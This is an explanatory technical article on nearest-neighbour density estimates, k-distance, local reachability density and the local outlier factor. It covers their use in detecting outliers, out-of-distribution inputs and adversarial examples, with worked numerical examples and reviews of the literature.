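# Nearest-neighbour density and local reachability density for detecting outliers and adversarial inputs

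## Why sparse regions are used to find unusual inputs

Nearest-neighbour density estimation measures how crowded the data are around a given point by finding the size of the region that holds a fixed number of the closest data points, say ten. The larger the region, the sparser the neighbourhood. Local reachability density is a smoothed variant of this measure, and the local outlier factor compares a point's local reachability density with that of its neighbours. People use these measures to pick out data that do not belong, such as fraudulent payments in a bank's records, faulty parts on a production line, kinds of photographs that were absent from an image classifier's training data, and images altered to make a classifier fail.

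All of these uses assume that normal data points lie close together and that abnormal ones lie apart from them. How well the methods work depends mostly on how true this is, which is more plausible for some kinds of abnormal data than for others.

### Outliers, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples

The standard definition of an outlier comes from the statistician Douglas Hawkins. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000), the paper that introduced the local outlier factor, cites it: a point is an outlier if it deviates enough from the rest of the data to make one suspect that a different mechanism generated it. Distances and densities are evidence only of the deviation, and the different mechanism has to be inferred from it. That inference can fail because a point with an ordinary origin can lie far from the rest, and one generated by a different mechanism can also land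 in the middle of ordinary data.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses cat pictures to illustrate the difference between a rare input and one from a different distribution. In a collection of cat pictures, a LaPerm is a rare breed but still a cat, while a dog comes from a different distribution. Some authors reserve "outlier" for the LaPerm and "anomaly" for the dog. The review drops this distinction because the methods for finding the two are essentially the same.

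An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a source not used in training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical test. A classifier learns the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like airplanes, cats and trucks. The detector then has to tell CIFAR-10 images from images in other collections, such as SVHN's photographs of house numbers. These are ordinary pictures of house numbers, and are OOD only relative to this model's training data. Conversely, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that an outlier may be in-distribution but come from a sparse part of the training distribution.

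The definition of a new source is partly a choice. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes absent from training, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when cartoons replace photographs. Most out-of-distribution (OOD) research tries to detect new classes. A good classifier should still recognize a cartoon cat, but it has no correct label to give a house number if that class was absent from training.

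An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a simple search procedure can find a tiny change that makes an image classifier misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe such changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. A person can't tell the altered picture from the original, and the distance between their pixel values is very small, yet the network no longer classifies it as a panda. Yang and colleagues class this as covariate shift because the picture still shows a panda. Unlike with a cartoon panda, someone chose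 the change using the model's errors as a guide, and the same person may go on to use the detector's errors in the same way.

### The concentration assumption

Ruff and colleagues precisely define this shared idea, usually called the concentration assumption. Let p(x) be the density of normal data at the point x. The assumption is that, for some cut-off τ, the region where p(x) > τ has a small volume but contains most of the normal data. Everything outside that region counts as abnormal. The normal data need not have a hard edge. For example, a standard bell curve extends along the whole number line, but about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

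There is a less visible half to the assumption, which concerns the abnormal data. Both Ruff and colleagues and *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) note that classic density methods implicitly treat anomalies as spread evenly over the whole space. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. As Li and colleagues set out, the odds that x is OOD depend on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x),

where the top line is the density of OOD inputs at x. If OOD inputs are equally likely everywhere, the top line is constant, so the points with the lowest normal density are also the points most likely to be OOD. In that case density is all that a detector needs. If OOD inputs cluster somewhere, it is not enough.

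Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional case in which normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow one of the same width centred on 2. The points 3 and −3 have the same normal density, about 0.0044, so a density score can't distinguish them. But the ratio of OOD density to normal density is e^(2x−2), which is about 55 at x = 3, so that point is very probably OOD, and about 0.0003 at x = −3, so that point almost certainly isn't.

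The assumption that outliers lie in sparse regions still seems a reasonable default for ordinary outliers. A sensor can fail or a clerk can mistype a figure in many ways, and there is no special reason for the resulting errors to cluster. But an empty region isn't always suspicious. *Constraining Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Free Regions* (2024) deals with cases where an expert knows that a region is normal even though it may contain no data. For example, a machine may have a permitted speed at which nobody has yet run it.

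OOD inputs should lie well away from the training data in the space of a network's internal features. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) still describes this as the core assumption of distance-based detection. The assumption is plausible, but *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) finds that it holds up for inputs very unlike the training data and works less well for similar ones. If the training data are pictures of cats, for example, an unfamiliar species of cat is much harder to detect than a house number.

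It is less clear that adversarial examples lie in sparse regions, because an attacker makes each one by changing a normal input slightly. A point's k-distance, r_k, is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. If an attacker moves a point by a distance ε, its k-distance can grow by at most ε, because the k points that were within r_k of the old position are all within r_k + ε of the new one. So if ε is small compared with r_k, the altered image sits in almost as dense a region of pixel space as the original.

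Distances between inputs can be quite different inside the network. An adversarial input has to change the internal features enough to alter the network's answer, and this change may move them into a region where training data are scarce. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* proposed something like this early on, describing adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find. But the features may instead move into a region where training data from the wrong class are dense, and only experiments can show which happens.

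### Why detectors measure distance between features

Distance between raw pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are. For example, each image could be a row of four pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black. A striped row is (1, 0, 1, 0), the same stripes shifted by one pixel are (0, 1, 0, 1), and a plain grey row is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The straight-line distance from the striped row to its shifted copy is 2, but its distance to the grey row is only 1, even though the grey row has no stripes.

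We can instead describe each row by its average brightness and the average jump between adjacent pixels. Both striped rows become (0.5, 1) and the grey row becomes (0.5, 0). The striped rows are now at distance 0 from each other and distance 1 from the grey row, which is much closer to how a person would group them.

Such a list of numbers is called a feature vector, or embedding. A neural network learns its features instead of having them written by hand. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list, and training adjusts the layers until the last one can identify the right class. Li and colleagues describe the classifier as a feature extractor followed by a classification layer, and detectors typically use the feature vector from just before that final layer. In ResNet-18, a small standard image network, this vector has 512 numbers. A language model similarly splits a sentence into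 short pieces and gives each piece a list of numbers, which each layer updates using the lists for the other pieces. The average of the final lists can serve as the sentence's feature vector. "The film bored me" and "I found the movie dull" share only one word, but a good model gives them feature vectors that are close together.

Ruff and colleagues make the same point with an image of a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to an image of a dog than to images of other cats. A useful feature vector would reflect whiskers and slit pupils and ignore fur colour.

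However, a network learns features that help with its training task, and these may not be the ones that help detect unusual inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. The task had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, and their feature vectors overlapped heavily. A standard distance score, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre, did barely better than chance at picking out the dogs. A nearest-neighbour score would probably not solve the problem, because dogs whose features overlap with those of cats lie close to cats in the training data.

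### Reference set, score and threshold

A detector of this kind needs a reference set, a score and a threshold. The reference set is the stored points against which the detector compares a new input. For a neural network, these are usually the feature vectors of training data. The score reduces the comparison to one number. A simple choice is the k-distance or, equivalently, the nearest-neighbour density, which falls as the k-distance grows. The threshold is the score at which the detector stops accepting inputs as normal. *ImageNet-OOD* writes the rule so that normal inputs have high scores. Distances and local outlier factors are instead high for unusual inputs, so a detector that uses them flags an input when its score is above the threshold.

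The score ranks inputs, which is sometimes all an investigator wants. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) treat choosing a threshold as a separate problem from choosing a distance. Ruff and colleagues relate the threshold to the consequences of mistakes. A hospital that must not miss a disease will accept many false alarms, while someone monitoring a fast stream of data can't investigate them all.

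The source of the reference set also matters. scikit-learn's manual page *Novelty and Outlier Detection* distinguishes searching a polluted dataset for its own outliers from comparing new inputs with clean data. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments, 30 of them near-identical frauds. If the bank searches these records with k = 10, each fraud's ten nearest neighbours are other frauds at tiny distances, so it looks as normal as any other payment. If the bank instead compares the 30 frauds with a reference set of legitimate payments, they may well lie far from everything in it, and can then be detected even though they resemble one another. The manual therefore requires that outliers not form a dense cluster when the dataset is polluted, but allows them to when the reference data is clean.

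The local outlier factor can score points within a data set or compare new points with a stored reference set, and scikit-learn has a separate mode for each. In the mode for new points, scikit-learn warns users not to score the stored points again, because each would be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. Most work on neural networks compares new inputs with a reference set. However, Ruff and colleagues think it is rare in practice to have a reference set in which every item is certainly normal, and they model real data as a mixture that includes some undetected anomalies.

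### Measuring how well a detector works

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". Normal inputs count as positives, so a false positive is an OOD input accepted as normal. Suppose twenty normal inputs, none of them in the reference set, have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five OOD inputs have scores of 11.5, 18.5, 24, 27 and 31. A threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty normal inputs, or 95%, and raises one false alarm. It also accepts the OOD inputs at 11.5 and 18.5, so FPR95 is two in five, or 40%.

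AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random abnormal input scores as more abnormal than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The example has 5 × 20 = 100 pairs to compare. The OOD input at 11.5 scores higher than 11 of the normal inputs, the one at 18.5 scores higher than 18, and the other three score higher than all 20. The abnormal input therefore scores higher in 89 of the 100 pairs, an AUROC of 89%. For comparison, the distance score in Li and colleagues' test with dogs had an AUROC of 53.7%.

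So the same detector has an AUROC of 89% but misses 40% of OOD inputs. When OOD inputs are rare, most of the inputs it flags are also normal. If ten OOD inputs arrive among 10,000 normal ones, the detector flags about 500 normal inputs and six OOD ones at this threshold. Real detectors can also have high miss rates. Across 14 image models, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for detectors that rely on the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence, instead of distances.

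Both figures also depend on which abnormal inputs the tester used. For adversarial examples, this depends largely on what the attacker knew. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), which proposes a neighbour-based detector, defines gray-box and white-box tests in the way most useful for detection. In a gray-box test, the attacker knows the model but not the detector, and so searches only for a small change that makes the model wrong. In a white-box test, the attacker knows both, and can search for a small change that also keeps the detector's score below the threshold. If the score is a distance, the attacker does this by moving the feature vector towards stored examples of the wrong class.

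Other sources define these terms differently. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and gray-box if the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses both terms for knowledge of the classifier and grades knowledge of the detector separately as zero, limited or perfect. An attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector is therefore gray-box in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* but white-box with zero knowledge of the detector in the 2021 review. So a detection rate under "white-box attack" means little without knowing whether the attacker was aware of the detector.

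## How a nearest-neighbour density estimate works

A probability density is probability per unit of volume, where "volume" means length on a line and area in the plane. If p(x) is the density at a point x, the probability that a new data point lands in a small region around x is about p(x) times the region's volume. For example, where the density is 0.3, a disc of area 0.01 contains about 0.3% of the data. A density can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Data spread evenly over an interval of length 0.5, for instance, have a density of 2.

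We rarely know p(x), but we can count how many of n data points fall in a region. If k of them fall in a region of volume V, then k/n estimates the region's probability, and dividing by V gives an estimate of the density:

f(x) = k / (n V).

Here f(x) is the estimate and p(x) is the true density. There are two main ways to use the formula, which Biau and Devroye (2015), in *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method*, describe as dual to each other. A kernel density estimate fixes the volume in advance and counts the points inside it. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) density estimate fixes the count k and grows a ball around x until it reaches the k-th nearest data point. The radius of that ball is the k-distance, r_k, so its volume is

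V = c_d r_k^d,

where d is the number of dimensions and c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. This is 2 on a line, π in the plane and 4π/3 in three dimensions.

The idea goes back to the statisticians Fix and Hodges, who in 1951 wanted to decide which of two populations an observation came from without assuming a formula for either. Loftsgaarden's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric classification and nonparametric density function estimation* (1965), developed it into a density estimator for any number of dimensions. Loftsgaarden objected that a poorly chosen size for a fixed region could badly distort the estimate, and suggested letting the sample determine the size instead. Loftsgaarden and his adviser, Quesenberry, published the estimator in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function* (1965).

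### A worked example

With 1,000 points in the plane and k = 10, k/n is 0.01. If the tenth-nearest point to one location is at distance 0.1, the disc of that radius has area π × 0.1² = 0.0314, and the estimated density is 0.01 / 0.0314 = 0.318. If the tenth-nearest point to another location is at distance 0.4, the disc has area 0.503, and the estimated density is 0.0199. The k-distance is four times larger at the second location and the estimated density is 16 times lower, because area grows with the square of the radius.

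Suppose that both estimates are right, that the density is roughly constant around each place, and that we use a window of fixed radius instead. With a radius of 0.1, the window holds ten points on average at the dense place but only 0.6 at the sparse one. More than half the time, it would hold no points at the sparse place, and the estimate there would be zero. With a radius of 0.4, the window holds a reasonable ten points on average at the sparse place but about 160 at the dense one, where it averages the density over an area 16 times as large as necessary and blurs any finer detail.

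In *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, Hjort (1986) describes smoothing by the same amount everywhere as a disadvantage of the kernel estimate. The kNN estimate instead uses small balls where data are plentiful and large ones where they are scarce.

### How much probability the ball holds

The ball around x always holds k data points, but the probability U that a future data point lands in it varies from sample to sample.

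U has the same distribution whatever the density looks like, as long as no single point has positive probability. Suppose we replace each data point's distance from x with the probability that a random point would land at least that close to x. The resulting n numbers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, just as a randomly chosen person is equally likely to be at any height percentile. U is the k-th smallest of these numbers, so it follows the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Its average is k/(n + 1), or just under 1% in the example.

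So k/n is about right for the probability in the ball. The trouble is that the estimate divides by V, and the average of a reciprocal is higher than the reciprocal of the average. If a volume is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is 1, but the average of 1/V is 1.33. For the Beta distribution above, the average of 1/U is exactly n/(k − 1). If the density is constant across the ball, then U = p(x)V, and k/(nV) averages

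k/(k − 1) × p(x).

This is 11% too high for k = 10 and 100% too high for k = 2. Hjort arrives at the same factor by an approximation. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, remove it by using

f(x) = (k − 1) / (n V),

as Loftsgaarden had already done in 1965. In the example, this lowers the two estimates from 0.318 and 0.0199 to 0.286 and 0.0179. Their ratio is still 16.

The corrected estimate is unbiased only if the density is constant across the ball, which is never true everywhere. The estimate generally reflects the average density in the ball rather than the density at its centre. Zhao and Lai explain that these can differ because the density varies within the ball or because part of the ball lies beyond the edge of the region where data occur.

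The Beta distribution also gives the amount of noise in the estimate. Even if the density is constant, the standard deviation of the corrected estimate is roughly 1/√(k − 2) of the true value when n is large, which is about 35% for k = 10 and 10% for k = 100. The 16-fold difference in the example is far too large to be noise of this kind, but two points whose estimates differ by 30% may well have the same density.

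### When the estimate converges to the true density

As the data grow, the estimate at a point x approaches the true density if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Hjort notes that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of an error above any chosen size goes to zero. The noise disappears as k grows. As k/n shrinks, the ball closes in on x, so the average density in the ball approaches the density at x.

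*The nearest neighbour method*, a textbook account, gives the square root of n as a typical k, which satisfies both conditions. For 1,000 points, k is 32, or 3.2% of the data, and for a million points, k is 1,000, or 0.1%. A fixed k = 10 doesn't satisfy the first condition. More data would bring the ten neighbours closer, but the noise would stay at about 35%.

A stronger kind of convergence requires the largest error anywhere to go to zero. Devroye and Wagner (1977), in *The Strong Uniform Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Density Estimates*, proved that this happens with probability one if k/n goes to zero, k/log n goes to infinity and the true density is uniformly continuous. The last condition holds for a bell curve but excludes densities with jumps, such as one that is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere.

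The logarithm comes from having to control the error at many points at once. In Biau and Devroye's version of the proof, the chance of an error larger than some fixed size at any one point is at most e^(−αk), for some positive α. They lay a grid of n^d points over the region that matters. The chance of a large error at any of the grid points is then at most

n^d × e^(−αk) = e^(d log n − αk),

which goes to zero if k grows faster than log n. Between grid points the estimate can't change much, because moving x by some distance changes r_k by at most that distance.

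*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the kNN estimate in its proofs, which need the estimate to be only within a constant factor of the true density. A k of only order log n achieves this wherever the density is high enough. This guarantee doesn't cover the sparsest regions, which matter most for finding outliers.

These results also hold for weighted versions of the estimate. Kernel estimates often give nearby points more weight than distant ones, and a kNN estimate can do the same inside its ball. Moore and Yackel (1977) showed in *Consistency Properties of Nearest Neighbor Density Function Estimators* that, roughly, a convergence theorem holds for the weighted kNN estimate if it holds for the fixed-width estimate both with the chosen weights and with equal weights.

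### How fast the error shrinks

Convergence could still be too slow to be useful. Zhao and Lai measure the error by adding up the absolute difference between f(x) and p(x) over the whole region where data occur. On a line, this is the area between the two curves. They prove that its expected value is at most a constant times

(k/n)^(1/d) + k^(−1/2).

The data are assumed to lie in a bounded region whose boundary has limited surface area. Inside the region, the density must stay between two positive limits and change no faster than a fixed rate per unit of distance.

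The first term is the bias. A ball that holds a fraction k/n of the data has a volume roughly proportional to k/n, so its radius is roughly proportional to (k/n)^(1/d). Because the density's rate of change is bounded, the average density in the ball differs from the density at the centre by at most a constant times the radius. Balls that cross the edge of the region have a larger bias, but they become rare quickly enough not to alter the rate. The second term is the noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

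A larger k increases the bias and reduces the noise. The two terms are equal when k = n^(2/(d+2)), and both are then n^(−1/(d+2)). Zhao and Lai also show that no other method can guarantee a faster rate under these assumptions, even if the exact region where data occur is known. The formula only describes how k should grow with n, because the bound leaves out constants that depend on the density, so a user can't rely on it to choose between 10 and 50. For classification, Hjort advises trying a few values and comparing the error rates.

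Each extra dimension increases the number of points needed to reduce the error. Halving an error proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)) requires multiplying n by 2^(d+2), which is 16 in two dimensions and 4,096 in ten. Someone who starts with 1,000 points would need 16,000 in two dimensions and about four million in ten.

| Dimensions | Best k grows as | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error | The same for a bell curve |
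|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(2/3) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | about 6 times |
| 2 | n^(1/2) | n^(−1/4) | 16 times | 8 times |
| 5 | n^(2/7) | n^(−1/7) | 128 times | about 23 times |
| 10 | n^(1/6) | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times | 128 times |

The last column shows how much the assumptions matter. A bell curve is smoother than the bound requires. Its slope changes gradually, so within a small ball the higher density on one side of the centre mostly cancels the lower density on the other. For such densities, Zhao and Lai prove that the error of a slightly modified kNN estimate shrinks as n^(−2/(d+4)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error in ten dimensions then takes about 128 times the data, compared with about 4,096 times in the worst case.

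Zhao and Lai checked these rates by simulation in one and two dimensions, averaging the error over 5,000 runs per setting. For evenly spread data, the exponents matched the theory, at 0.33 in one dimension and 0.25 in two. For bell curves, they were 0.39 in one dimension and 0.31 in two, close to the predicted 0.40 and 0.33. Ten dimensions is also few for a neural network, whose feature vectors often have hundreds.

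### Errors at edges and in tails

Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true density is 1, and let k = 10. In the middle of the interval, five of the ten nearest points lie on each side. The k-distance is about 0.005, the "ball" is an interval of length 0.01, and the estimate is (10/1,000) / 0.01 = 1. At x = 0, all ten neighbours lie on the right, so the k-distance is about 0.01. The ball still extends equally far in both directions, so its length is 0.02 and the estimate is only (10/1,000) / 0.02 = 0.5.

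More data doesn't help, because it shrinks both distances but still leaves half of the interval around 0 empty. At the corner of a square, three-quarters of the disc is empty, so the estimate is a quarter of the true density. At the corner of a ten-dimensional cube, the estimate is 1/1,024 of the true density. An ordinary point at the edge of the normal data can therefore look as if it were in a sparse region.

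This hardly affects the total error, because the strip near the edge where it happens gets thinner as n grows. But the largest error never goes to zero. If we know the region where data occur, we can fix this by using only the volume of the part of the ball inside that region. At x = 0, this reduces the length from 0.02 to 0.01 and brings the estimate back to 1. Zhao and Lai prove that the largest error then does go to zero, and that no method can guarantee this for every possible region without knowing the region.

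*Empirical estimation of entropy functionals with confidence* (2010) describes a way to reduce the bias when the region is unknown. The method identifies the data points that seem to be near the edge and replaces the density estimate at each one with the estimate at a nearby interior point. Under the paper's assumptions, the bias near the edge then shrinks as (k/n)^(1/d) instead of staying constant. This may be useful for studying a fixed data set, but it would be risky in a detector, because it assumes that a point at the edge belongs with the normal data, which is what the detector is meant to test.

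The estimate also fails far from the data. Suppose 1,000 points follow a standard bell curve, and we estimate the density at x = 10 with k = 10. The ten nearest points are the ten largest values in the sample, and the furthest of these from x is typically around 2.3. So r_k is about 7.7 and the estimate is 0.01 / 15.4, or about 0.00065. The true density is about 8 × 10^(−23), so the estimate is too high by a factor of nearly 10^19.

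Beyond the last data point on a line, the k-distance grows linearly with x, so the estimate falls only as 1/x. The area under a curve that falls this slowly is infinite, whereas the area under a true density is 1. Biau and Devroye prove that the integral is infinite for every data set, every k and every number of dimensions. The kNN estimate is therefore never a probability density, and its total error over an unbounded space is infinite. *The nearest neighbour method* concludes that the estimate is unlikely to suit anyone who needs the whole density.

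However, these heavy tails are mostly harmless for finding outliers. At x = 20 the estimate falls to about 0.00028, so the more distant point still gets the lower density. A kernel estimate that counts points within a distance of 1 would give zero at both points and could not rank them.

### When kernel estimates do better

To compare the two methods on unbounded data, Zhao and Lai avoided the infinite integral by setting a maximum radius. If the k-distance exceeds the maximum, they count the points within that radius instead. This truncated estimate is a fixed-window estimate where data are scarce and a kNN estimate elsewhere.

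The comparison depends on how heavy the tails of the true density are. Zhao and Lai describe this with a number β between 0 and 1, such that the probability of a data point landing where the density is below t is at most a constant times t^β. A small β means a good deal of the data lies in sparse regions. Normal distributions have a β of 1 or very close to it. The Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, has a β of 1/2.

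If β is at least 1/2, the truncated kNN and kernel estimates converge at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. If β is below 1/2, the truncated kNN estimate converges faster. Its balls grow in the tails, which increases the bias but reduces the noise, while the kernel's window stays the same size and often contains almost no points there.

This result requires the slope and curvature of the density to shrink along with the density itself, so that a large ball in the tail adds little bias. Earlier work, which found that kNN estimates do worse than kernel estimates on heavy tails, assumed only that the curvature stays below some limit. That allows the density to bend sharply even where it is very low, and a large ball there gives a large bias. Zhao and Lai's assumption holds for many familiar distributions, including the Gaussian, exponential and Cauchy,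 but a user can't easily check it on real data.

Their simulations, with both methods tuned as well as possible, favour kNN less than the theory might suggest. The kernel estimate did slightly better on the Cauchy distribution, while the truncated kNN estimate did better on a distribution with β = 1/3, by a margin that grew with the sample size. The theorem covers only kernels that have the same width everywhere and ignore points beyond it. Hjort mentions kernel estimates whose width varies with the local density, which would remove at least some of kNN's advantage.

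A kNN density estimate is easy to compute and adapts to the data. For data without very heavy tails, though, a well-tuned kernel estimate is about as accurate and, unlike the kNN estimate, integrates to 1. A detector only has to put points in the right order, which is a much weaker requirement than estimating their density accurately.

### The k-distance as an outlier score

If only the order of the points matters, there is no need to calculate their density. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, 2000) proposed ranking the points in a data set by k-distance and treating those with the largest k-distances as outliers. The user chooses k and how many outliers to return.

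Ramaswamy and colleagues were improving on a definition by Knorr and Ng, under which a point is an outlier if no more than a certain number of other points lie within a certain distance of it. Their objections to this fixed-window count resemble the objections to kernel estimates. The user has to find a suitable distance by trial and error, and the definition only classifies each point as an outlier or not. The k-distance needs no preset distance and measures how extreme each point is.

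Calculating the k-distance for every point can be slow, since the simplest method compares every pair. Ramaswamy and colleagues sped this up by grouping nearby points and calculating upper and lower limits for the k-distances in each group. They could then skip any group whose upper limit was too low for its points to rank among the top outliers. In their experiments, this was more than ten times faster than the simpler algorithms.

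The k-distance ranks points in exactly the same order as the kNN density estimate, only reversed. In

f(x) = k / (n c_d r_k^d),

the values of k, n, c_d and d are the same for every point, so only r_k varies, and f(x) always falls as r_k rises. In the plane with 1,000 points and k = 10, k-distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 correspond to densities of 0.318, 0.0796 and 0.0199. Flagging points with a k-distance above 0.2 is the same as flagging points with a density below 0.0796. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC and the same FPR95. Replacing k with k − 1 makes no difference either, because it multiplies every density by the same number.

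Converting k-distance to density changes the size of the differences between points. A k-distance four times larger means a density 16 times lower in the plane, but about a million times lower in ten dimensions. This could badly mislead someone who reads the density as a measure of how suspicious a point is, but it doesn't affect someone who uses only the ranking. Errors that differ from point to point can change the ranking itself. For example, the bias at edges raises the k-distance of ordinary points there, which affects the ranking whichever score we use.

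*Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) still uses the k-distance, measured from a new input to its k-th nearest normal training point. It takes the logarithm of this distance, with an adjustment for k, as the score and typically sets the threshold from the scores of normal data. For a fixed k, taking the logarithm doesn't change how inputs are ranked. The paper's contribution is a statistical test that controls the probability of a false detection.

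A common variant uses the average distance to all k nearest neighbours instead of the distance to the k-th alone. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, treat both as cases of one formula. If the distances to the k nearest neighbours are s_1, s_2 and so on up to s_k, the score is

((s_1^q + s_2^q + … + s_k^q) / k)^(1/q).

When q = 1, the score is the average distance. As q grows, the largest distance gets more weight, and the score approaches the k-distance.

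Ranking points by their average distance to the k nearest neighbours doesn't always give the same order as the kNN density estimate, which ranks them by k-distance. With k = 3, suppose one point has neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and another has neighbours at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The first has the larger k-distance (0.9 against 0.8), but the second has the larger average (0.7 against 0.4) because it has no close neighbours. The average is less sensitive to the choice of k, since adding one more neighbour changes it only a little.

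In Gu and colleagues' tests, the average did slightly better than the k-distance. On more than 20,000 synthetic benchmark data sets, they counted a method as failing when its AUROC was not clearly better than a random ranking's. The average failed on 56.5% of these data sets and the k-distance on 58.3%. On six data sets with between 30 and 4,970 dimensions, the average had the higher AUROC every time, by at most about 3.4 percentage points. On 23 other real data sets, they found no statistically significant difference between the two.

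Both scores use the same distance scale for the whole data set, so when clusters differ in density, an ordinary member of a loose cluster can score as more abnormal than a point just outside a tight one.

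## Reachability distance, local reachability density and the local outlier factor

Breunig and colleagues introduced the local outlier factor to handle data whose clusters differ in density. Their motivating example has 502 points in the plane: 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight cluster and two outliers. One outlier lies far from both clusters and is easy to find. The other, A, lies just outside the tight cluster. A is closer to that cluster than any point in the loose cluster is to its nearest neighbour, so A stands out only in comparison with the tight cluster.

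### Why no single distance threshold works

Breunig and colleagues tested this example against the definition used in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets* (Knorr and Ng, 1998). Under that definition, a point is an outlier if at least a fraction p of the data lies further than a distance D from it.

The definition covers some older statistical rules. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a common rule treats values at least 3σ from the mean as outliers. Knorr and Ng showed that this is the same as setting p = 0.9988 and D = 0.13σ. The density at 3σ from the mean is about 0.0044/σ, so an interval extending 0.13σ to each side holds about 0.12% of the data, and the other 99.88% lies outside it.

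The definition also found sensible outliers in ice-hockey statistics. With p = 0.997 and D = 5, it identified Chris Osgood, a goalkeeper who scored on his only shot in 50 games, giving him a shooting percentage of 100.

In the 502-point example, no choice of p and D isolates A. Suppose first that D is smaller than the distance from A to the tight cluster. Then no other point lies within D of A, so the rule can flag A. But no other point lies within D of any member of the loose cluster either, so the rule also flags all 400 of them.

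As D increases, the ball around A reaches into the tight cluster and soon contains more points than a ball of the same size in the loose cluster. Any p that flags A then also flags many ordinary members of the loose cluster, and some values of p flag those members but not A.

Breunig and colleagues state this last step for every larger D, which is slightly too strong. If D is close to the width of the loose cluster, a ball in the middle of that cluster can hold several hundred points, while the ball around A holds little more than the 100 points of the tight cluster. The rule could then flag A without flagging the middle of the loose cluster. Their conclusion still holds if the tight cluster is much narrower than D, because a ball around any of its members then holds nearly the same points as the ball around A, and the rule would flag the whole tight cluster too.

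### From reachability distance to the local outlier factor

The solution came out of research on clustering. In 1999, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *OPTICS-OF*, published a forerunner of the local outlier factor that borrowed the reachability distance from a clustering algorithm called OPTICS. Algorithms of this kind treat a point o as part of a cluster's core, at a given radius, if at least a minimum number of points lie within that radius of it. The reachability distance of p with respect to o is the smallest radius at which o is a core point and p lies within reach of it. The first condition needs a radius of at least o's k-distance, and the second needs a radius of at least the distance between p and o. The smallest radius that meets both is the larger of the two:

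reach-dist(p, o) = max(r_k(o), d(p, o)).

Here r_k(o) is the k-distance of o and d(p, o) is the ordinary distance. The original papers call the number of neighbours MinPts, after the minimum number of points in the clustering algorithms.

The k-distance neighbourhood of p, written N_k(p), contains every other point whose distance from p is at most p's k-distance. It usually has k members but can have more when there are ties. For example, if one point lies at distance 1, two at distance 2 and three at distance 3, then the 4-distance is 3 and the neighbourhood has six members.

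The local reachability density (LRD) of p is one divided by its average reachability distance to the points in this neighbourhood:

LRD(p) = 1 / (average of reach-dist(p, o) over all o in N_k(p)).

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares p with its neighbours:

LOF(p) = (average of LRD(o) over all o in N_k(p)) / LRD(p).

If p has the same LRD as its neighbours, its LOF is 1. If its LRD is half of theirs, its LOF is 2.

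The reachability distance from a point p to its neighbour o is the true distance between them, with o's k-distance as a floor. Every point closer to o than this floor therefore gets the same value. Small differences in distance within a crowded area are mostly chance, and the floor removes them. A larger k raises the floor and so smooths more. With k = 1, the floor has no effect, because if o is the nearest neighbour of p, then o's own nearest neighbour is at most as far from o as p is.

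The floor depends only on o, so swapping p and o can change the reachability distance. A true distance must be the same in both directions, which is why Schubert (2013), in *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining*, calls "reachability distance" a slight misnomer and writes it with an arrow to show its direction.

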